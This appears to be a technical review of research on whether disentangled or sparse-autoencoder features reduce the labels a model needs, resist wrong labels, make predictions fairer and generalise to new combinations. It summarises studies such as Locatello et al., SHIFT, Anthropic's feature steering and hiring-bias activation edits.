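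An ordinary L2-regularised probe therefore gains nothing from disentanglement that only rotates the axes. Ng also lists support vector machines with the usual kernels as rotation-invariant, along with neural networks trained by backpropagation from random starting weights that favour no direction. Decision trees that split on one input at a time are not on the list, so they could benefit, as could L1 logistic regression.

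The theorem does not rule out gains for other learners. A VAE may mix factors in a curved way that no rotation can undo, and then even a neural network may need extra examples to separate them. Many networks also learn with optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so does not treat all axes alike. But the codes in most disentanglement experiments have only about ten dimensions, and a hundred examples are plenty for a linear learner with ten weights, whichever way the axes point. In theory, disentanglement should greatly reduce the number of examples needed only when the code is long, few of its dimensions matter, and the learner is designed to find those few.

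### Predicting the factors themselves

The study in which Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled pictures cannot identify the separated code was also the first large test of whether separation saves labels. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods, six penalty strengths, seven data sets and 50 random seeds. They then trained classifiers to predict each factor from the ten-number codes and calculated

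statistical efficiency = accuracy with 100 examples / accuracy with 10,000 examples

Efficiency is a classifier's accuracy with 100 labelled examples divided by its accuracy with 10,000, so one that reaches 60% and then 80% has an efficiency of 0.75. If disentanglement helps when labels are scarce, more disentangled codes should have an efficiency closer to 1. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable tendency for this to happen, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. Boosted trees normally split on one dimension at a time, so rotation invariance cannot explain why disentanglement did not reliably improve their efficiency.

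The ratio is an imperfect measure, however. A nearly useless code that gives 30% accuracy with either number of examples has a perfect efficiency of 1, and a code that raises both accuracies by the same proportion scores no higher. Accuracy itself tended to rise with most of the disentanglement scores on dSprites, a data set of simple shapes, and to some extent on Shapes3D, which shows objects in a coloured room, but not on the other data sets. Even where the two rose together, Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy.

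They also warned that their models had not disentangled the factors reliably, so better models might give a different result. The method and penalty strength together explained only 59% of the variation in the scores, and the rest came from the random seed. Settings that scored well on one data set did at least as well as a randomly chosen model on another in only 59% of trials. Computing a disentanglement score also takes many labels, so a developer who has to label thousands of pictures to find out which model is disentangled will probably use more labels than the model saves.

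Locatello and colleagues kept the negative conclusion in their longer 2020 version, which covered eight data sets. But they limited it to the task they had tested and acknowledged compelling evidence of a benefit in tasks that require reasoning about several factors at once.

### Solving visual puzzles

That evidence came mainly from the three-by-three picture puzzles of van Steenkiste and colleagues. They trained 360 models on two data sets, froze the resulting codes, and trained ten reasoning networks on each model's codes, 3,600 in all. Each network scores every candidate answer by comparing the pictures in pairs. To test whether more disentangled codes led to higher accuracy, the researchers used the rank correlation, which is 1 if ranking the models by disentanglement and by accuracy gives the same order, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

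During the first 20,000 training steps, the FactorVAE score correlated strongly with accuracy and MIG only weakly. This makes sense, because both the FactorVAE score and the puzzles depend on detecting a factor that stays constant. By 100,000 steps, no disentanglement score still correlated strongly with accuracy, and the original model's error in reconstructing its pictures had become a much better predictor. Van Steenkiste and colleagues explain that a network with enough training can learn to use a mixed code but cannot recover information the code has lost.

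The early advantage is real, but it arose with far more labels than "few samples" suggests. Every training step used 32 new puzzles, so a network had trained on 32,000 labelled puzzles by the earliest measurement, at 1,000 steps, and 640,000 by 20,000 steps. The experiment shows that separation can speed up learning on a fairly hard task, but it does not test learning from ten or a hundred labels.

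*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) later repeated the puzzles with models that disentangle more reliably. It trained them on pairs of pictures that share some factors, as two nearby frames of a video do. The model is not told which factors these are. The method, Ada-GVAE, encodes both pictures and measures how much the codes differ in each dimension. It treats a dimension as shared if its difference is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences. For differences of 0.1, 0.3 and 3.9, the midpoint is 2.0, so the first two dimensions count as shared. The model replaces the two codes' values in those dimensions with a common average, then rebuilds both pictures. It can do this well only if the shared dimensions carry what the pictures have in common.

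Ada-GVAE gave consistently more disentangled codes than the unsupervised methods. Its training error was enough to identify good models, so model selection needed no labels, which avoids a difficulty in the earlier study. On the Shapes3D puzzles, models with lower error led to higher accuracy when the solver was trained on few puzzles, but the benefit again disappeared with more. Locatello and colleagues think this agrees with van Steenkiste's result.

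This support is weaker than it first appears, because the error in rebuilding the pairs predicted success, rather than a disentanglement score. A low error requires the model to separate shared factors from changed ones and the code to retain enough information to rebuild the pictures. Either could have helped the solver.

*DAReN* (Sahu, Basioti and Pavlovic, 2021) trained the representation and the solver together and reported improvements in both disentanglement and puzzle accuracy. The model assumes that some factor stays constant along each row, and it averages the dimensions that vary least there. This builds the rule of the puzzle into the model, so the gain in accuracy may come from that rather than from better disentanglement.

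### Separated factors or readable ones

In *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the information in a representation, rather than the separation of factors, explains the puzzle results. They trained 360 VAEs of the usual disentangling kinds and 360 models with BYOL, a general-purpose method. BYOL alters a picture in two ways, for example by cropping it, and trains a network to give both versions similar codes. Its loss does not encourage the network to put separate factors in separate dimensions. The researchers trained ten solvers on each representation, 7,200 in total. Half used the network architecture from the earlier study and half were transformers.

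The best BYOL representations did better than the best VAEs although they were much less disentangled. On the Shapes3D puzzles, the original type of solver reached 87.1% with BYOL and 84.8% with a VAE. The VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.60 on a measure suited to codes of different lengths, and BYOL had 0.13. Transformers reached 88.0% with BYOL and 87.0% with a VAE. BYOL also led on the dSprites puzzles, by 3.5 points with the original solver and by nearly 12 with transformers. Nai and colleagues plotted the best models' learning curves on Shapes3D, and neither kind of representation had a clear advantage in speed.

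This comparison shows that a solver can do well without disentangled codes, but it doesn't explain why disentanglement scores had predicted success among VAEs. To explain this, Nai and colleagues measured each code's "informativeness", meaning how accurately a linear classifier could read the factors from it. Among the VAEs on Shapes3D, the rank correlation with puzzle accuracy after 5,000 steps was 0.91 for informativeness and 0.62 for the FactorVAE score. Among the BYOL models, it was 0.77 for informativeness and −0.32 for the FactorVAE score. They argue that the earlier study missed the strength of the link between informativeness and accuracy because it underestimated how well linear classifiers could read the factors.

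Informative VAEs also tend to be disentangled, so the researchers needed a way to tell the two properties apart. They took each model's disentanglement score and subtracted the average score of the five models closest to it in informativeness:

adjusted score = score − average score of the five nearest models

A positive value means a model is more disentangled than others whose factors are about equally easy to read. With this adjustment, the correlation between the FactorVAE score and accuracy after 1,000 steps fell from 0.56 to 0.26, and the correlation with accuracy after 5,000 steps fell from 0.62 to 0.10. Disentanglement therefore has a modest benefit early in training that mostly disappears later.

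These results fit Ng's argument well, because a rotated code is just as informative in this sense as the original. A solver seems to benefit most when a linear classifier can extract the factors, and giving each factor its own dimension is only one way to make that possible.

The adjustment may be too strict, though. If separating the factors made some VAEs easy to read, comparing only equally readable models hides part of the benefit. Nai and colleagues argue convincingly that disentanglement is unnecessary for these puzzles, but less convincingly that it never helped. For someone choosing a model, the BYOL result probably matters more, because it shows that a method not designed to separate the factors can provide the same advantage.

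### Few labels and wrong labels with monosemantic features

Monosemantic features have been tested more directly with scarce labels, on photographs instead of synthetic scenes. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an image network without labels on ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, then fine-tuned it on different shares of the labelled training set. In one version they used the standard loss. In the other, they set negative activations in the final layer to zero before classification, which makes features sparser and more specific to one class.

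With 10% of the labels, the second version raised accuracy on new pictures from 49.2% to 52.9%. The gain was 2.0 points with 20% of the labels and 0.5 with all of them. Accuracy on the training pictures went down, so the change seems to work by reducing overfitting. The standard version reached 60.8% with 20% of the labels, and interpolating between its results suggests that it would need about 13% of the labels to reach 52.9% accuracy. On this estimate, the more monosemantic features save around a fifth of the labels, which is useful but much less than the difference between logarithmic and linear growth in the number of labels needed.

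Wrong labels produced a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues froze the features, randomly changed some of the training labels to other classes, and trained a linear classifier. They compared ordinary features with the latents of a TopK sparse autoencoder and with features from a network whose activations could not be negative during its initial training. Accuracy on ImageNet-100, in per cent, was:

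| Wrong training labels | Ordinary features | SAE latents | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8 | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 63.3 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| 30% | 60.1 | 60.7 | 63.8 |
| 60% | 54.9 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 90% | 34.5 | 45.7 | 48.1 |

Learning is still possible with 90% wrong labels because the errors are spread over 99 other classes, so the correct class keeps 10% of the labels and each wrong one gets about 0.9%. On CIFAR-100, another set of photographs, the SAE's advantage at this noise level was only 2.6 points, compared with 9.6 for the non-negative features. Both methods also gained little when the labels were correct but the test pictures were unusual. On sketches, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 24.4% with the SAE and to 25.2% with the non-negative features.

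Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on the toy model of superposition. Suppose a representation has room for one number and the label depends on two concepts, x₁ and x₂. The representation can store x₁ alone, which is monosemantic, or the mixture x₁ − x₂. The mixture contains information about both concepts and separates the two classes better when the labels are correct. But it varies more within a class, and its separation of the classes suffers more when labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues proved that in this small case x₁ alone separates the classes at least as well as the mixture when at least 25% of the labels are wrong. They found the same reversal when they trained a toy network with 40 concepts and 20 dimensions. With correct labels, mixed features scored 58% and monosemantic features 50%. With 90% of the labels wrong, mixed features scored 26% and monosemantic features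 31%.

It is less clear how far the photograph results depend on monosemanticity, since none of the features came close to having a single meaning. For each dimension, the researchers measured what share of the pictures that activate it belong to the most common class among them. On ImageNet-100 this share was 1.0% for ordinary features, 7.2% for the SAE and 12.3% for the non-negative features. Sparse activations could limit overfitting for reasons unrelated to meaning, and another regulariser might work equally well. In language models, Kantamneni and colleagues found no consistent gain from SAE probes, even with few examples or wrong labels.

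Zhang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a language model, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat from 2023. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and with their own sparse version of LoRA. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the sparse version raised accuracy from 92.8% to 94.8%. It also kept the model's average score for harmful responses at 3.5, while ordinary LoRA raised it from 4.8 to 7.9. When they trained on general instructions instead, the two versions had nearly equal harm scores, 6.0 and 6.1. Zhang and colleagues used the share of zero activations as a stand-in for monosemanticity, so they measured how sparse the changes to the model were and did not test whether each unit had one meaning.

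## Whether separated features make predictions fairer

Developers often have no record of the attributes they most want a predictor to ignore. A company that doesn't store its applicants' ethnicity, for example, can't easily check its screening model for ethnic bias or remove it through training. Separated features might still help, because a model trained to predict something unrelated to ethnicity would tend to give little weight to a dimension that encoded only ethnicity, even if nobody knew which dimension that was.

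### How an accurate predictor can be unfair

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, tested this idea using demographic parity. A predictor satisfies demographic parity if it gives each answer equally often in every group. They measured violations with the score

unfairness = average over groups s of TV( p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s) )

Here ŷ is the prediction, p(ŷ) is how often the predictor gives each answer overall, and p(ŷ | s) is how often it does so within group s. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes/no prediction, TV is the absolute difference between the two rates of "yes".

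In an invented example, a company has 600 applicants in two equal groups, and half of each group is skilled. Skilled members of group A hold a certificate, but the schools that group B attends don't issue one. Everyone with a certificate is therefore skilled, while only 150 of the 450 applicants without one are, or a third. The predictor labels as skilled everyone with a certificate and a random third of the rest.

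| | Applicants | With certificate | Without certificate | Predicted skilled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 150 | 150 | 200 | 67% |
| Group B | 300 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 33% |
| Everyone | 600 | 150 | 450 | 300 | 50% |

Each group's rate is 0.17 away from the overall rate, so the unfairness is 0.17. Skill and group are independent, and the predictor's probabilities are exactly right given only the certificate, yet it calls members of group A skilled twice as often. The unfairness comes from the data, because the certificate depends on both skill and group. Locatello and colleagues used a counterexample of this form to prove that a perfect classifier, meaning one with p(ŷ | x) = p(y | x) for input x and target y, can violate demographic parity even if the target and the sensitive factor are independent.

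No representation could fix this particular case. The files contain nothing about the skill of anyone in group B, and the company can reach parity only by ignoring the certificate and making worse predictions. Separation is more promising when the input contains both factors in a scrambled form, as a picture does. Suppose that one part of the code, r_y, depends only on the target, and another part, r_s, depends only on the sensitive factor. Since the two factors are independent,

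p(y | r_y, r_s) = p(y | r_y)

and the best predictor has no use for r_s. A predictor trained on a mixed code has to undo the mixture itself. Where it fails, its mistakes may differ from group to group.

When the target and the sensitive factor are independent, only mistakes can make a predictor unfair, because a predictor that is always right gives each answer at the same rate in every group. If the groups are also the same size, the unfairness score can't exceed twice the error rate, so a predictor with 95% accuracy scores at most 0.10. Any representation that makes the target easier to predict will therefore tend to look fairer, whether or not it separates the factors.

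### Disentanglement scores and unfairness

Locatello and colleagues reused 12,600 VAEs trained on seven data sets for their earlier study of labels. On each data set they took every pair of factors, treated one as the target and the other as sensitive, and trained boosted trees on 10,000 labelled examples to predict the target. This produced more than 90,000 predictors. They used the values of the sensitive factor only afterwards to calculate unfairness, then averaged the results for each representation.

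The unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25 on five of the seven data sets, although all the factors were independent. It also varied a great deal among representations of the same data. On every data set, higher scores on five of the six disentanglement measures went with lower unfairness. The link was strongest for DCI, followed by MIG. The exception was Modularity, another measure of whether each dimension depends on only one factor.

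To control for accuracy, the researchers compared each model with the five closest to it in accuracy. Nai and colleagues later used the same kind of adjustment on the visual puzzles. The correlations became weaker but mostly held. The exceptions were four of the scores, including DCI and MIG, on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys, and the FactorVAE score and a similar one on Shapes3D. Accuracy therefore doesn't seem to explain all of the benefit, but the rest depends on the data set and on how disentanglement is measured.

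These results are all correlational, because Locatello and colleagues didn't make a code more disentangled while keeping everything else about it the same. They warn that a different collection of models might show a different relationship. They tested only VAEs, so the study can't show whether a general-purpose method such as BYOL, which did better than VAEs on the puzzles, would also have been fairer.

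A simpler way of choosing a model also did well. The researchers trained the same classifier on many representations and picked the representation that gave the most accurate predictions of the target. Its predictions were fairer than those from a randomly chosen representation 84.2% of the time. This method requires labels for the target, but not knowledge of the sensitive factor or a disentanglement score. However, it doesn't guarantee fairer predictions, and it depends on the target and the sensitive factor being independent.

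### Correlated factors

Assuming that features vary independently is convenient for synthetic pictures but fits people poorly. Taller people tend to have longer feet, an example Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) use in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. They trained 4,260 models on pictures in which they had deliberately correlated two factors. In one version of Shapes3D, for instance, object size rose with the viewing angle.

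They also proved that the usual training objective discourages separating the factors in such data. Because a VAE's reference distribution has independent dimensions, a model that encoded height and foot length in separate dimensions would generate too many tall people with small feet. The model has to mix the two factors to match the data exactly. The trained models typically used one dimension for the line along which both factors rise together and another for departures from that line, much like the earlier code made of colour + position and colour − position.

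Träuble and colleagues measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the code, with a higher score meaning more mixing. The score for size and viewing angle rose from 0.08 when they were independent to 0.38 at the strongest correlation. The increase was smaller on the other data sets, from 0.11 to 0.17 on dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 on pictures of a robot arm. Unfairness, which they calculated from the mutual information between dimensions and factors, also rose with the correlation. Standard disentanglement scores, computed over all the factors, were not enough to reveal this mixing, so a developer could pick the model with the best score and still get one that mixes the two correlated factors.

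A few labels were enough to undo much of the mixing. The researchers found the two mixed dimensions, used linear regression to predict the true factors from them, and replaced the dimensions with the predictions. With 100 labelled examples the mixing score fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and with 10,000 it fell only to 0.15. The method failed when more than two dimensions were mixed or when a factor had no natural order, as with colours. It also requires labels for the sensitive factor, and the hope in the 2019 study was to do without them.

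Ada-GVAE, the method that learns from pairs of pictures, worked even better. When the two pictures in each pair differed in one factor, the models often reached a perfect DCI score despite the correlation, and their unfairness fell sharply, occasionally to zero. But as Träuble and colleagues acknowledge, such pairs are hard to find for the attributes that matter most in fairness. Nobody can photograph the same applicant with two different ethnicities, for example.

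Even labels for every factor are not enough if the training objective enforces the wrong kind of independence. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that independent parts of a code can't accurately represent correlated factors. Height and foot length, for example, are correlated, so dimensions that represent them accurately must be correlated too. Making those dimensions independent loses information. The paper instead proposes conditional independence, which allows the parts to be related only to the extent that the factors are. Codes trained this way still performed well when the correlation changed in the test data.

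Demographic parity is also harder to justify when group membership is correlated with the trait being predicted. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B are skilled, a predictor that classifies everyone correctly has an unfairness of 0.10. A perfectly separated skill dimension would have the same score, and a developer could lower it only by making the predictor wrong about some people. Later work on language models therefore mostly uses other tests, such as accuracy in the group with the worst results, or whether an answer changes when only the person's race changes.

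### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best-known fairness experiment with sparse autoencoders is in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Marks and his colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

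The classifier took the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, as input and mostly learned gender. On the balanced test set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. A classifier can't do well on both, because gender and profession imply opposite answers for half of the biographies.

The repair, called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

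1. Find the SAE latents that most affect the classifier's answers on the biased training data. There were 67.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each latent and decide whether it has anything to do with the task. The researchers judged 55 latents irrelevant, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women.
3. Set those latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
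4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with the latents still off.

At no point does the method use gender labels or biographies of male nurses and female professors. The researchers compared it with several alternatives, and the results on the balanced test set, in per cent, were:

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
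| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Keyword method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| 55 neurons removed using labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 latents removed using labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The comparison with neurons supports using SAEs. The researchers couldn't interpret the neurons well enough to choose which to remove, and even removing 55 neurons picked using the balanced data gave a much worse result. The keyword method is a better comparison because, like SHIFT, it doesn't need gender labels. It measures each biography's similarity to 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those 20 numbers. It achieved much of the improvement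 without an SAE.

### Deleting the words instead

Gender is unusually easy to detect in a biography because words like "she" and "Mr" reveal it. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports the results of deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the text and training a linear classifier on the biased data. Using activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the classifier reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group, almost the same as SHIFT with retraining.

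Word deletion matched SHIFT less closely at layer 4, where SHIFT had operated, reaching 86.5%. If the author chose layer 1 after looking at balanced data, deletion had an advantage over SHIFT. But the task hardly needs a language model. The author also trained a classifier on a different model's embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the model processes any context. This classifier reached 92.7% after the gendered words were deleted.

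SHIFT itself also relied heavily on single words. Removing only the 10 latents from the embedding SAE gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group. Removing only the other 45 latents gave 84% and 58.5%. An embedding latent can respond only to the current token, so most of the benefit did not require the SAEs to find an abstract concept of gender.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already seen the same pattern in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, with 86% from the embedding SAE alone. Editing a single TopK SAE at layer 4 gave 90%, compared with 88% for the original set of SAEs throughout the model. This suggests that better SAEs can find gender in later layers too, though it doesn't show that they beat word deletion.

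The same researchers turned SHIFT into an automatic test by having a language model judge the latents, and added product reviews in which the kind of product was correlated with the rating. They designed the test to compare SAEs with each other, so it omits other ways of removing a concept. The test also doesn't always measure fairness. On Gemma-2-2B, a larger model than Pythia-70M, the biased classifier relied mostly on profession, so the researchers removed profession to improve its predictions of gender. For architects and journalists, this raised accuracy on gender from 69% to 94%. This is good evidence that the latents can separate two concepts, but it doesn't show that separating them makes screening applicants fairer.

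SHIFT still has one advantage over deleting gendered words. A developer has to know about gender bias before deleting the words, but someone reading through the latents might notice a bias they hadn't thought of. Marks considers this less important than being able to remove a known bias without data that isolate it. The Forum post suggests trying SHIFT on differences that no list of words could capture, such as whether a reward model, which scores answers during training, gives higher scores to correct answers or to flattering ones.

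Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, find a single gender direction in a language model's activations without labelled data or an SAE, and use it to reduce gender bias.

### Reducing bias in language models that answer questions

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, rather than a small classifier. The researchers chose 29 SAE latents related to social bias and politics and turned each one up or down. They then tested the model's general knowledge and gave it BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that measures nine kinds of social bias. Moderate changes (steering factors between −5 and 5) did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but accuracy fell steeply outside that range.

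Turning up some latents reduced bias. One labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. A similar latent for neutrality lowered bias in all nine categories but slightly reduced accuracy. Other latents had effects that didn't match their labels. Raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. On questions about immigration, a latent for opposition to abortion changed the model's answers by 21.6%, while one about immigration changed them by 3.9%.

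These side effects matter for fairness because a developer who fixes one bias may make another worse. The study provides less evidence on whether SAEs are the best tool. In a preliminary comparison on the political questions, prompts had about as much effect as the latents and were about as well targeted. Anthropic did not compare the latents with ordinary steering directions computed from labelled examples.

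*Shifting Perspectives* (2025) builds ordinary steering directions from pairs of BBQ questions that differ only in whether the chosen answer is the more or the less stereotypical one. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found more damage to factual recall and reasoning in a different model, although its aim was to make the model refuse harmful requests. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects latents by their correlation with performance. On BBQ, the most strongly correlated latent was labelled "HTML tags and structured data elements", and most of the others concerned subjects such as programming and project management. If steering with these latents improves the score, it may be by changing how the model handles the format of the test, and the labels are little help in predicting how steering would affect a real decision.

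Hiring decisions are a more realistic test. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Prompts that warned against discrimination worked in simple versions of the task. But when the researchers added details about the company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for the groups differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the warnings. The models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

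Karvonen and Marks removed the bias by editing activations, but without an SAE. They took the average activations for each group in a set of artificial examples and used the difference, after some rescaling, as a direction u. For every new activation vector v, the edit is essentially

v′ = v + (b − v·u) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate then has the same value along u. This reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1, in models such as Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B. Those two lost less than half a point on a test of general knowledge, while the Gemma-3 models lost 1 to 3.7 points. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was the candidate's college. Artificial examples were enough to isolate race and gender here, which makes it less likely that developers will need an SAE for these particular attributes.

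Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, directly compared SAE latents with an anti-bias prompt. In two versions of Gemma-2, they found a latent that fires on phrases such as "African American" in hospital notes, but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison. Turning it up increased the share of predictions that a patient would become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The latent clearly exposed a hidden association, since the models' written explanations never mentioned race.

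Setting the latent to zero also reduced bias in a simple task. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and setting the latent to zero lowered it to 46%. Zeroing the latent also reduced bias more than the instruction did for the two other conditions they tried.

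On tasks closer to medical practice, the anti-bias prompt worked better than turning off latents, reversing the earlier result. The models read a real patient's notes and judged the risk of a condition, or read a case description and decided whether to give pain medication. Ahsan and Wallace changed only the stated race and compared the answers. They now turned off seven race-related latents in the smaller model and nine in the larger one, which had no effect in three of the five tests and very little in the other two. The largest effect was for uterine fibroids, where describing a patient as Black multiplied the odds of a "yes" by about 1.67 on average with the latents on and about 1.58 with them off. The anti-bias prompt significantly reduced the difference between the answers in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

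Prompts did better than latents on the medical tasks, but Karvonen and Marks found that prompts failed in hiring while averaged directions worked. The two studies used different models and decisions, so they don't show whether averaged directions would also have worked on the medical notes. One possible reason for the different results is that a direction computed from whole groups of examples captures everything that differs between the groups, while a handful of latents chosen because their descriptions mention race captures only part of that difference.

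Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in realistic notes the models spread information about race across many latents, mixed with clinical concepts. Removing all of those latents could make the models' medical judgements worse. To keep some, a person would have to decide whether a latent for, say, high blood pressure in pregnancy is used as medical evidence or as a sign of the patient's race, which the latent's description alone doesn't show.

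## Whether disentangled models handle new combinations of familiar factors

Researchers also hoped that disentanglement would help models handle new combinations of familiar properties, an ability called compositional generalisation. Someone who has seen red squares, blue squares and blue circles will recognise a red circle the first time they see one, and a model with separate dimensions for colour and shape should be able to do the same.

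The example needs the blue squares. If the training data contained only red squares and blue circles, colour and shape would always change together, and the data would not show whether the label "red" referred to the colour or to the corners. With blue squares included, each factor also changes on its own, and the red circle is the only missing combination.

### Easier and harder tests

The difficulty of testing a model on new combinations depends on how much the training data leave out. Suppose the pictures show squares, circles and hearts at 40 horizontal positions. If only the hearts at position 20 are missing, the training data include hearts at positions 19 and 21, and the model can succeed by interpolating between them. If every heart in the right half is missing, the model has to combine the heart shape with positions that appeared in training only with squares and circles. Researchers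 call this harder split recombination-to-range. If all three shapes are missing from the right half, the positions are new, and the task is extrapolation rather than recombination.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) measures difficulty by a number c, the fewest factors that a test picture may share with the closest training picture. Suppose a model has to name the size, colour and shape of a small blue cube. With c = 2, only small blue cubes are missing from training. The model has seen small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes, each of which shares two factors with the test picture. With c = 1, the training data contain no small blue objects, no small cubes and no blue cubes, so the closest picture shares one factor.

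A model that had merged size and shape into a single "small cube" unit could pass the test with c = 2, because its training data would include small cubes in other colours. It would fail with c = 1, so that version is a much better test of whether the model represents the factors separately.

### Failures from 2021 to 2023

The best-known negative result comes from Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*. They trained three kinds of VAE on two data sets, leaving some combinations of factors out of training, and tested whether the models could reconstruct pictures of the missing combinations. The models succeeded on some of the easiest splits but failed on the harder ones, and the more disentangled models did no better. The researchers concluded that disentanglement is not enough for the more difficult forms of generalisation.

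A model may reconstruct a new picture badly because its encoder gives the picture the wrong code, or because its decoder cannot draw the picture from the right code. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found that when a model failed, its encoder was already placing the new combinations in the wrong part of the code. Models succeeded mainly when few examples were missing from training or when the two factors affected separate parts of the picture. Floor colour and object shape, for example, affect different pixels, while shape and rotation are harder to recombine because both determine the object's outline.

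*Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Lukas Schott and colleagues, 2022) showed that the problem also affected networks trained with labels for the factors, and that many design features meant to help networks generalise were not enough to solve it.

Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, objected that reconstruction is a poor way to judge a representation, since the result depends on the decoder and errors in pixels are a crude measure of picture quality. They tested the encoder instead. They picked a shape and a size, such as small squares, removed every picture with that combination, and trained a VAE on the rest. They then trained a small neural network to read shape and size from the codes of the remaining pictures and tested it on the missing ones. Their score is adjusted for guessing:

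score = max( 0, (a − r) / (1 − r) )

Here a is the accuracy and r is the accuracy expected by chance. With three equally common shapes, for example, an accuracy of 60% gives a score of 0.40. The β-VAE's scores, in per cent, were:

| Data set | Shape, new combinations | Shape, ordinary test | Size, new combinations | Size, ordinary test | Both right, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.0 | 82.4 | 61.6 | 66.2 | 0.0 |
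| Shapes3D | 33.0 | 96.3 | 67.7 | 96.9 | 14.8 |
| MPI3D | 89.0 | 90.5 | 3.7 | 77.4 | 2.3 |

On dSprites and MPI3D, which shows objects on the end of a robot arm, the β-VAE did almost as well as usual on one factor and failed completely on the other. This would happen if the model matched a new combination to a familiar one that shared a single factor, so that a small square became a small heart, for example. Five other VAE-based models also scored around zero on these two data sets when both factors had to be right. On Shapes3D, the best of them reached 30%. A fully supervised method scored above 95% on ordinary test pictures but 0% on new combinations in all three data sets.

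The classifier may cause some of the errors. If training contains no small squares, a network that reads shape from the code can learn that small objects are never squares, even if the code separates the factors perfectly. Mahon and colleagues considered this unlikely and repeated the test with a linear classifier, which they argue could not learn such a rule. It did even worse. But a linear classifier could learn a rough version of the rule by lowering its score for "square" as size decreases, so the test does not fully rule out the classifier as a cause.

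Their results also disagree with the 2021 study on one point. Models with higher disentanglement scores did better on new combinations. On Shapes3D, where models succeeded often enough to be compared, the correlation with accuracy was 0.80 for MIG. Within DCI, it was 0.82 for completeness, 0.74 for informativeness and only 0.47 for disentanglement itself. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how easily a classifier can read the factors, as in the puzzle experiments of Nai and colleagues. The comparison covers only a handful of methods, and most of them failed most of the time.

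### Encoders that have already seen the new values

Disentanglement looks more useful when the encoder's training data covers everything in the test and only the classifier trained on its codes has to generalise. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) compared this case with the harder one in which the test images also differ from the encoder's training data. They made a million simulated pictures of a robot finger and a cube, varying seven factors: three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. They also took 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

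They trained 1,080 VAEs on simulated pictures with eight cube colours. Half of the models learned from single pictures and the other half from pairs that differed in one factor, in the manner of Ada-GVAE. The researchers then trained predictors to read the other six factors from the codes and tested them in several ways:

| Predictor learns from | Test pictures | Has the encoder seen such pictures? | Link between disentanglement and accuracy |
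|---|---|---|---|
| One or four cube colours | The other colours among the eight | Yes | Strong for boosted trees, mild for neural networks |
| All eight colours | Four new colours | No | Weaker, but present for boosted trees |
| All eight colours | Photographs of the real robot | No | Minor at best |

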